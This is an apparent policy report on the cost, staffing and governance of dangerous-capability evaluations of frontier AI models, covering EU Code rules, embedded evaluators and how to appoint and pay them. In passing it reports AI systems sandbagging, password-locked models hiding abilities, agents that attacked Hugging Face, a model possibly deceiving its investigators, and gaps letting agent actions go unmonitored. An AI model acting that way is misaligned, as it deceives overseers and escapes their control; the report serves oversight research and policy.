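Suppose a team tests a model on 100 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and each attempt costs $20 in model usage. The total is $20,000, or $200,000 with 100 attempts per task. The table adds the other costs, using invented but plausible figures and ten attempts per task.

| Part | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building tasks | 100 tasks, 40 expert hours each, $150 an hour | $600,000 |
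| Human baselines | 3 experts on each task, 8 hours each, $150 an hour | $360,000 |
| First round of runs | 100 tasks, 10 attempts, $20 each | $20,000 |
| Demonstrations for fine-tuning | 200 demonstrations, 6 expert hours each, $150 an hour | $180,000 |
| Second round, on the fine-tuned model | As the first round | $20,000 |
| Engineers | 4 people for 3 months, $400,000 a year each | $400,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,580,000** |

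The table leaves out the cost of secure premises and of computation for fine-tuning, which is usually small when the fine-tuning uses a few hundred demonstrations. On these assumptions, model usage is less than 3% of the total. Raising the number of attempts to 100 in both rounds would bring the total to $1.94 million.

Longer runs would raise the cost. Kapoor and colleagues' runs used 2.5 billion tokens, so they paid about $16 per million. At that rate, one attempt with AISI's budget of 50 million tokens would cost $800. Ten attempts at each task would cost $800,000 per round, and the whole evaluation would cost $3.14 million, about half of it for model usage. The actual cost might be much lower, because an agent on a long run repeatedly rereads the same text, and developers often charge less for repeated text.

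A team can avoid much of this expense by giving large token budgets only to the tasks that need them. Running every attempt with 10 million tokens first costs $160,000. If the model still fails 40 tasks on every attempt, ten more attempts at each with 50 million tokens cost $320,000. The total of $480,000 is 40% less than giving every attempt the full budget. This works when testers need to know whether the model can ever solve a task, but less well when they need to know how reliably it does so.

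It is harder to save money on reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues graded 32,000 attempts in one version of their password experiments, using small, cheap models. At $20 per attempt, the same number would add $640,000 to the cost for one kind of task.

### How this compares with building the model

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice and rents for $2 an hour, a training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. This figure excludes salaries, data and failed experiments, so the full cost of the model is much higher. The hypothetical hacking evaluation would add 1.1% to the cost of the training run, or 2.3% with the very long attempts.

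The EU Code requires signatories to consider four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Four evaluations at the invented price would cost $6.3 million. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* puts OpenAI's revenue in March 2026 at $2 billion a month, so the company was taking in $6.3 million about every two and a quarter hours.

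A company of that size can't plausibly claim that good elicitation is too expensive, but it has a better case when it complains about delay. If waiting four weeks for evaluators cost OpenAI just 1% of a month's revenue, it would lose $20 million, three times the price of the tests. Giving evaluators earlier checkpoints would therefore save such a developer more than cheaper testing would.

### Who counts as qualified

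An elicitation team needs machine-learning engineers who can build scaffolds, fine-tune models and tell a spurious failure from a real one. A virologist without that training may not realise that the model failed because its scaffold cut off the instructions. The team also needs experts in the dangerous subject, since an engineer may miss an error that would make a laboratory plan fail. Some nuclear and biological tests also need people cleared to see classified information, because nobody else can write the questions or judge how close an answer comes to a real weapon. Developers need a government's help to meet that requirement.

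Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. It gives three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
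- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

These criteria are sensible for screening applicants, but a team could meet them and still be poor at elicitation. A regulator could give each team password-locked models like those in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, withhold the password, and measure how much of the hidden ability the team recovers. This would test elicitation skill more directly than a list of publications does, at least for the kinds of underperformance that researchers know how to build into a model.

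The appendix also requires that teams have adequate staffing, enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to inspect results and fix bugs or refusals that artificially lower the score. The Code doesn't quantify any of these requirements. A developer that uses outside evaluators may rely on the evaluators' own assurance that they have enough staff, and evaluators that want the work have some reason to give that assurance too readily.

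A shortage of qualified people can also mean that no outside evaluation takes place. Under Appendix 3.5, a developer may go ahead without one if it searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify by how much.

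### How much evaluators can take on

Funding for independent evaluation grew quickly in 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Vals AI, which tests models on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 and announced a $40 million funding round.

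Hiring has been slower. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was short of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR had around 35 employees then and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff when CNBC wrote about it in October 2026.

METR's salaries seem competitive with those at AI developers. OpenAI advertised a research post on its Preparedness team, which assesses dangerous capabilities, at $295,000 to $445,000, close to METR's range. But developers can also offer shares and access to unreleased models. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) describes economists, philosophers and policy experts leaving for AI companies, and suggests that access may tempt them even more than money. Few of those recruits would have been building scaffolds, but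 the same things presumably attract engineers.

As a rough calculation, suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and each model needs an evaluation for each of the Code's four risks. In the invented budget, each evaluation takes four engineers three months, or one person-year. The 160 evaluations would therefore need 160 engineers working for a year, more than three times METR's entire staff. METR also does other work. Besides summaries of two pre-release evaluations, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, its list of updates for January to early November 2026 includes four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two attempts to defeat companies' systems for monitoring their own agents, one of which kept one staff member busy for three weeks.

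The demand would be lower if developers used the Code's exemption for models no more dangerous than earlier ones, or if one team tested several risks together. Even so, a law requiring independent evaluators to fine-tune every frontier model next year would probably produce many shallow tests.

Large consultancies could supply more people. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, though that sum covers much more than evaluation. A firm with many staff may still lack the skill to elicit dangerous capabilities well.

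Evaluators' published budgets also understate the cost of their work. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies but uses significant free tokens from them. Ottenheimer, citing METR's report, says METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used roughly $400,000 of credits donated by OpenAI. That is less than 1% of the $71 million, so METR could now pay for the credits itself. An organisation that raised $1 million a year would have to either accept the developer's credits, with the conflict of interest they bring, or run a smaller test.

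### What the government bodies need

When the EU Code appeared in July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter called for a large increase in the AI Office's staff, backing a proposal for 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties, which would give a unit of 100 roughly 7 to 20 people per developer, enough to read reports closely and repeat some tests. But they warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computation threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission narrows the definition, even 100 people would spend much of their time on models far from the frontier.

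The chairs thought recruitment mattered as much as staff numbers, and cited the UK's AISI as a good example. AISI used its own headhunters, some of whom travelled to California, paid technical staff much more than the usual government rate, and hired quickly. It attracted experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even though it has no regulation to enforce. The AI Office, which does have regulation to enforce, buys some of its expertise from outside. For example, METR has a contract to help the Office develop methods for assessing loss-of-control risks.

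Weak government testing capacity can also be expensive for developers. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Hashim cites an Axios report that the delay was partly meant to give the government time to finish its testing framework. Hiring more testers a year earlier might have cost the public much less than the delay cost OpenAI and its customers.

### Smaller developers and shared tests

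With the same chip and price as before, a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations costs about $14 million. Four evaluations costing $6.3 million in total would add 45% to that, a serious burden for a start-up.

The Code says smaller companies should be able to comply in simpler ways and may be exempt from some reporting. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. It is reasonable to exempt a small company from paperwork, but exempting it from elicitation is much harder to defend, because a dangerous open-weight model can do the same harm whoever releases it.

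A fairer exemption depends on the model. Under the Code, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks are already acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. This should suit many small developers, whose models are often well behind the frontier. However, the developer must know the reference model in detail. The Code treats a developer as having this knowledge if it built the reference model or has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A start-up releasing its first model may therefore have nothing to compare it with, whereas an established company can use its last model. The AI Office could fix this by assessing a few open-weight models and declaring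 them acceptable references for everyone.

Shared test suites would also cut the cost. In the invented budget, building the tasks and collecting human baselines account for $960,000 of the $1.58 million. If ten developers split that expense equally, each would pay $96,000 of it, and its whole evaluation would cost $716,000. The Code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. An independent body should keep the held-out tasks and run the final tests, so that the tasks stay out of training data. It would still need to adapt its scaffold and fine-tuning to each model, and to replace the tasks once most models solved them.

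Pooled money could pay for such a body. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to fund evaluators jointly, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. If companies paid into the pool in proportion to their revenue, small developers could afford proper evaluations.

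### Whether AI agents are making elicitation cheaper

AI systems already do some of the most tedious evaluation work. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used one to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and it exposed many cases of cheating. Stronger models can also write scaffolds for weaker ones, as in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, but a frontier model has no stronger model to help it.

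Other savings come from running fewer or shorter tests. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the early part of a run whether the agent will succeed, so that testers can stop the run early. On three benchmarks, this saved many steps and tokens while keeping each agent's success rate and the rankings close to those from full runs. The method works well for comparing products but is risky for finding dangerous abilities. Agents solved some of AISI's hacking tasks only after more than 10 million tokens, and a predictor trained on earlier agents might have stopped those runs too soon.

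Using fewer tasks has a similar limit. daily.dev's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a summary of the Hugging Face article, says testers can shrink question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models correctly, but can shrink agent benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. A regulator needs to know whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, which a correct ranking does not show.

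In the invented budget, agents that did half the engineers' work would save $200,000, but moving from $20 attempts to 50-million-token attempts would add $1.56 million. On those figures, automation lowers the cost of a given amount of elicitation, but the total bill still rises because newer models can use much more computation.

An automated evaluator may also be unreliable in the cases that matter most. Ottenheimer points out that METR's Hugging Face investigation relied on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and that METR acknowledged in its report that it could not rule out that the model had deceived its investigators. A model reviewing its own transcripts, or those of a closely related model, might miss sandbagging or conceal it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by having another developer's model review the transcripts and people check a random sample of its judgements.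 The human checks take up the time of experts who are already in short supply.

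## Developers, independent evaluators or governments: who should test

Most of the people who can elicit a frontier model's full capabilities work for the companies that build such models. Having developers run the tests makes good use of this scarce expertise, but developers also have the most to gain from a low score. Independent evaluators and governments have better incentives but less access. A rule can combine these groups by having one organisation run the elicitation and another check how well it was done.

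### The case for developers

The argument for letting developers test their own models has three premises:

1. Good elicitation depends on knowing the model well.
2. The developer knows its model best and can fine-tune it cheaply.
3. The developer will use these advantages to find the highest score it can.

Knowing the model well helps evaluators more in some cases than in others. OpenAI's staff worked out that the official harness for ARC-AGI-3 was discarding their model's reasoning, and outsiders might have taken much longer to notice. But METR's general-purpose scaffolds did about as well on long tasks as the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. In biology, a virologist's sense of where laboratory work goes wrong may help more than familiarity with the model.

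Few people dispute that developers have the best access to their models. They can fine-tune a model months before its release. Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that in-house testing lets developers find weaknesses during training and change the safeguards before deployment. Part of this advantage is artificial, though, because developers could give outsiders much of the same access.

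The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that developers will try to get a high score. They have an interest in a low score, which can distort the result even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose a model's true score on a hacking test is 55%, the threshold is 50%, and random error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 5 points. A single test would put the model below the threshold about 16% of the time. Now suppose the testers suspect a bug whenever the score is too high, and rerun the test up to twice, stopping once a score falls below the threshold. If the runs are independent, the testers will get a score below the threshold about 40% of the time.

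OpenAI staff looked for faults in the harness when a higher ARC-AGI-3 score was good publicity, but kept to a simple scaffold when a high hacking score could have stopped the release of gpt-oss. This may be a coincidence, since the two projects were about a year apart and involved very different tasks, but it is what one would expect if developers put more effort into elicitation when a high score benefits them.

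Developers have reasons to want accurate evaluations. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns a security company, argues that models going rogue are a business risk for their developers. However, most of the harm from a misused model would fall on people outside the company, so the developer has a weaker interest in an accurate score than the public does.

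A rival developer would have the skill to test a model and, unlike the model's own developer, no motive to find a low score. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety and misalignment tests on each other's publicly released models. The exercise did not measure how dangerous the models could become with strong elicitation. It also seems very unlikely that either company would let the other fine-tune an unreleased model. Rivals that expect to test each other again might also test leniently.

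### The case for independent evaluators

An independent evaluator doesn't sell the model, so it loses no revenue when the model scores high, but it can lose the developer's goodwill. NPR reports that METR disclosed this pressure in one of its reports, writing that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR says it controls its own methods.

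Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths with the developers during their careers. Excluding everyone with a former colleague at OpenAI would rule out much of the field. Evaluators can at least remove the clearest conflicts. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. But this rule doesn't address the organisation's own wish to be invited back for the next model.

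Independent evaluators also need enough access and time to find what the developer missed, and SecureBio's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that they don't get it. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing before the model's release, and SecureBio narrowed its tests to fit but then got only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power, which lets them almost dictate terms.

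A four-day outside test can do harm if readers treat it as a full one. The developer can truthfully say that independent experts tested the model, and few readers will check how long they spent. SecureBio limited that danger by publishing the number of days its test took.

Outsiders can also bring knowledge that no single company has. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by FAR.AI, emphasises the number and variety of people who can report flaws, including doctors and lawyers. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders look for flaws in released products, but it matters less for a hacking evaluation that needs engineers, fine-tuning access and weeks of work.

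### The case for governments

Unlike other testers, governments hold classified knowledge about weapons, which some nuclear and biological tests require, and can pass laws that compel a developer to cooperate. Government testers also don't depend on the developer for money.

The power to compel access to models exists mainly in the EU, where the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The UK's AISI and American government testers rely largely on agreements with developers. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* classes both AISI and OpenAI's own network of outside testers as a "second party", between in-house teams and the general public. AISI is freer to reach its own conclusions than this grouping implies, but the grouping is accurate about access, since AISI and OpenAI's network both test by invitation.

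A government may also be biased. It may want its country's companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and its intelligence agencies may prefer to conceal a model's hacking ability and use it. Either interest could lead officials to accept a weak test or keep a strong one secret. Publishing the method and the score, with dangerous details removed, would make this harder.

A further objection is that governments lack the staff and speed to test every model. In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute tried to address this by authorising the company Scale AI to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports Scale's argument that governments would have to spend time and money building their own testing infrastructure and still probably could not meet the demand. Scale had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also made most of its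 money selling training data for AI, so some of the developers it tested could have been its customers.

The institute's arrangement with Scale added capacity but did not draw on the classified knowledge and right of access that make government testing valuable. Scale planned to test mathematics, reasoning and coding, which require no classified knowledge. Developers took part voluntarily and could choose whether to share the results with the institute. Delegation would be more useful if the government kept the classified tests for its own staff and gave the contractor the same right of access as the government.

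### Running the elicitation and checking it

Since developers have the access and outsiders have the better motive, it makes sense for the developer to do most of the elicitation and for an outsider to look for what the developer missed. The outsider can do this in several ways, which catch different kinds of under-elicitation.

| What the outsider does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
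| Repeats the developer's tests with the same set-up | Lucky low scores, selective reporting, scoring errors | A weak scaffold or small budget, since both teams use it |
| Runs new tests or stronger elicitation | Weak scaffolds, small budgets, and sandbagging if it can fine-tune | Methods that neither team thinks of |
| Reviews methods and transcripts | Spurious failures, mislabelled failures, fine-tuning that was careless or skipped | Methods nobody tried, and records the developer leaves out |

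In the invented example of 40 hacking tasks, repeating Team A's test would give roughly 10% again. The second result would show only that a plain prompt produces a low score, though it would look like stronger confirmation. Repetition is therefore the least useful check when the developer has chosen a weak method. It also requires the least spending on computation. At the prices in the earlier budget, another round of runs costs $20,000, while new demonstrations, the runs on the fine-tuned model and the engineers' time cost about $600,000.

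Reviewing transcripts is worth the time when they are short. Suppose an avoidable fault caused 5% of the model's failures. A reviewer who reads 60 randomly chosen failures has about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. At 15 minutes each, this takes 15 hours. The reviewer has to choose the sample, since a developer could pick failures that look convincing. Unlike a compliance auditor, the reviewer also judges whether the method was good enough, even if the developer's policy permitted it.

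The review is much harder when a run lasts for millions of tokens or many agents act together. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had only two days on site at first and six in total, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which may bias its judgement of the company, but the investigators acknowledged the problem in their own report.

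It is sensible to review first, then direct the expensive work at the weaknesses found. If the transcripts show a model stopping early, as gpt-oss did on hacking tasks, the outside team can build a scaffold that makes it continue. If they show tens of thousands of wasted tokens, the team can try a larger budget. It should then report a new score on tasks the developer has not seen. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy as well as developers, partly to protect such held-out tasks.

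When two teams get different scores for the same model, a regulator should use the higher one, provided the model did not have the answers in advance. Averaging a 10% result with a 60% result would treat the weaker team's failure as evidence against a capability the stronger team had demonstrated. Readers also need enough detail to compare the two results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), observes that developers, governments and outside evaluators follow different disclosure norms because their positions and interests differ, and proposes common principles for reporting.

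### Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code and its exemptions

The EU Code adopts much of this division of labour. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluations in addition to the developer's internal ones. The outside evaluators must be qualified and independent, and independence means, at a minimum, that the developer has no control over their conclusions.

It is harder to decide how much business an evaluator may do with the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A huge consultancy could meet that standard while earning a lot from the developer, because it does not depend on any single client. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further and rules out any other significant business between the two. The difference affects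 Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic's models and, NPR reports, also encourages other businesses to adopt Anthropic's tools.

The appendix exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model, and it also exempts developers that find no qualified evaluator. The first exemption is reasonable for small changes and leaves evaluators more time for new models. It should rarely apply to a major release from a leading developer, because a model that scores clearly higher than its predecessor on dangerous abilities does not qualify.

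The comparison uses lightweight benchmarks, which can miss a newer model's advantage. AISI found that newer models pull ahead mainly with large token budgets, so two models may look equal on a quick test even though the newer one is considerably more dangerous with 50 million tokens. Small increases can also add up. If every exempt model could serve as the reference for the next, and each scored one point higher than the last, ten releases would raise scores by ten points without any outside evaluation. The AI Office could prevent both problems by requiring that the reference model has had its own outside evaluation, and by asking for at least one comparison with a large token budget.

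The exemption for failed searches is easier to abuse, since the developer sets the terms on offer. A company that offers four days of access and demands control over publication may well receive no acceptable applications, and could then claim the exemption. But removing the exemption while so few teams can do the work would block some releases because every evaluator was busy. A better remedy is for the AI Office to ask for the terms of the offer and talk to the evaluators who declined it.

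The developer's duty to allow for the extra uncertainty could be effective if the AI Office specified how large the allowance must be. In the earlier safety-margin example, the model with three months until its next test passed by one point, so adding two points to the margin for the missing outside evaluation would have made it fail. If the AI Office instead accepts a sentence acknowledging the uncertainty, the exemption places no extra burden on the developer.

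The rule therefore stays intact for the most advanced models only if the AI Office checks how developers use the exemptions. The Code has another gap that receives less attention. It requires each developer to assess at least once a year whether it has followed its own safety framework, but the developer does this assessment itself.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company developing it long before customers get it, and may behave differently if it recognises a test. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, a point for which Apollo cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026). For example, a hacking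 score cannot show whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it uses the model.

Working inside the company would also help evaluators with elicitation. They could find out whether the safety team tested the model with a simple scaffold while the product team had a much better one. They could start testing at early checkpoints, and ask engineers why a model kept failing in a particular way. Outsiders with access only to the model would have little chance of learning any of this.

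On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, promising "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, published an open letter six days later with more than 100 signatories. It set out five minimum conditions:

- **Independence:** evaluators keep editorial control, and no payment depends on their findings.
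- **Variety:** each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them make their disagreements known.
- **Transparency:** evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to narrow, time-limited redactions, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- **Protection:** the company cannot retaliate against unwelcome findings, and evaluators can rely on continued funding.
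- **Access:** evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The Forum points to its AEF-1 standard as one way to make such conditions concrete, and counts METR's *Frontier Risk Report* among the standard's early uses. Many of the signatories work for evaluators that would gain from more demand for their services, which is a reason to examine their claims about how much evaluation is needed. This interest hardly undermines the conditions, though, since several of them restrict evaluators as well as developers.

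OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they rely on safety claims, which are specific assertions about a model that evidence can test. Each claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Developers then combine their claims into a safety case, a structured argument that they are managing the risks adequately. This is close to the duty that Barnett and Thiergart proposed, which would also make developers defend their elicitation and so give outsiders something specific to challenge.

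Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also builds on claims that evaluators can verify or falsify. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Working from claims is also risky because the developer writes them. If a company never claims that its model is bad at hacking, the evaluator has no hacking claim to test. A regulator could avoid this by requiring a minimum list of claims for every model, including one about the strength of elicitation for each dangerous domain.

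OpenAI's principles differ from the Forum's conditions mainly on access and publication. The Forum asks for the same access as senior employees have, while according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, OpenAI wants access to be proportionate to the assessment and within legal, security and intellectual property limits. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but delaying a capability score could mean the public learns of a danger only after the model is released.

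### What was in place by December

Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) show how much the terms vary. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot at OpenAI from the summer, which the table also includes.

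| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (pilot) | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
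| SecureBio with Anthropic | Review of one chapter of the August risk report | Lowest of three tiers | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments, of alignment and monitoring | For alignment, checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | After OpenAI has redacted confidential information |

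OpenAI's other two assessors are Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

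The summer pilot is the best evidence so far that outside researchers embedded with a developer find problems it has missed. In three weeks, two researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which only a summary is public.

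Critics say the November agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

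OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Those are fair points about a first attempt, but they don't explain why Anthropic could offer METR wider access a month earlier. Tomek Korbak, a safety employee whom OpenAI had dismissed, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise". He knew the work well because he had been the technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, but he also has reason to be critical of his former employer.

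Anthropic's arrangement also has limits. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the internal documents. Anthropic also imposes much stricter terms on its other evaluators than on METR.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes deal more with how models behave and how well safeguards work than with the most a model can do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes evaluations of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The company's September principles had also listed capabilities in chemistry, biology, hacking and self-improvement as an area for outside assessment, but none of the four agreements centres on them. METR may run elicitation experiments at OpenAI, but it will use them to look for misaligned behaviour. SecureBio's role at Anthropic is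 to review the company's own chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Accenture's remit includes evaluating models, but Anthropic had given few details of how that would work. By early December, embedding had done little to show whether the developers' own capability tests were strong enough.

### Who appoints the evaluator and who pays

In every arrangement so far, the developer has chosen its own evaluator. This is quick and lets a company pick people it trusts with its secrets, but it also lets the company avoid anyone who might embarrass it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

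Financial auditing shows the danger of an evaluator doing other work for the company it evaluates. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. An evaluator that sells a developer's products to other businesses has a similar reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if the developer pays nothing extra for a favourable result.

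A public registry, such as the one California plans under AB 1405, can keep out unqualified or obviously conflicted evaluators. But if developers may choose any evaluator on the list, they can still look for the most lenient one. Evaluators who want work then have a reason to be lenient, so the registry doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

Alternatively, a regulator could assign the evaluator and pay it from a common fund. The best evidence for this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random,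 paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the assignment, the central payment or the repeat measurements accounted for most of the effect. Its approach is also harder to apply to AI, because a second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but nobody knows a model's true limit. An evaluator on a fixed fee might stop after a week of easy prompting. A regulator could counter this by occasionally paying a second team to try to beat the first team's score, or by secretly including a password-locked model in the tests. Evaluators who repeatedly missed substantial capabilities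 would get no more assignments.

A common fund could be small relative to the industry. The 160 evaluations a year estimated earlier would cost about $253 million at the hypothetical price of $1.58 million each. A 0.5% levy on developers' revenue would cover this once their combined revenue reached about $51 billion a year. The fund would also pay for computing, so evaluators would no longer need free credits from the companies they test.

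Having a regulator assign evaluators also has drawbacks. The regulator might choose a team that has no experience with the model's scaffold, or one that the developer has good reason not to trust with its secrets. To give the developer some protection without letting it choose its evaluator, the regulator could allow it to reject a team for a stated security reason and then assign the next one itself. Politicians could also put pressure on the regulator, so the fund would need rules that make it hard to punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

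Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. If Anthropic withdrew the invitation, METR could complain publicly, but no regulator would send it back. The analogy therefore works better as an argument for assigning evaluators than as a description of the current arrangement.

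Better ways of appointing and paying evaluators would not help much if evaluators are given the wrong job. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In capability evaluations, the equivalent mistake would be to have a well-paid, fully independent evaluator merely repeat the developer's plain-prompt tests. Whoever appoints the evaluator should therefore require it to try to get a higher score from the model than the developer did, and give it the fine-tuning access and time to do so.

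## Should the law require it? The argument for a mandate and the objections

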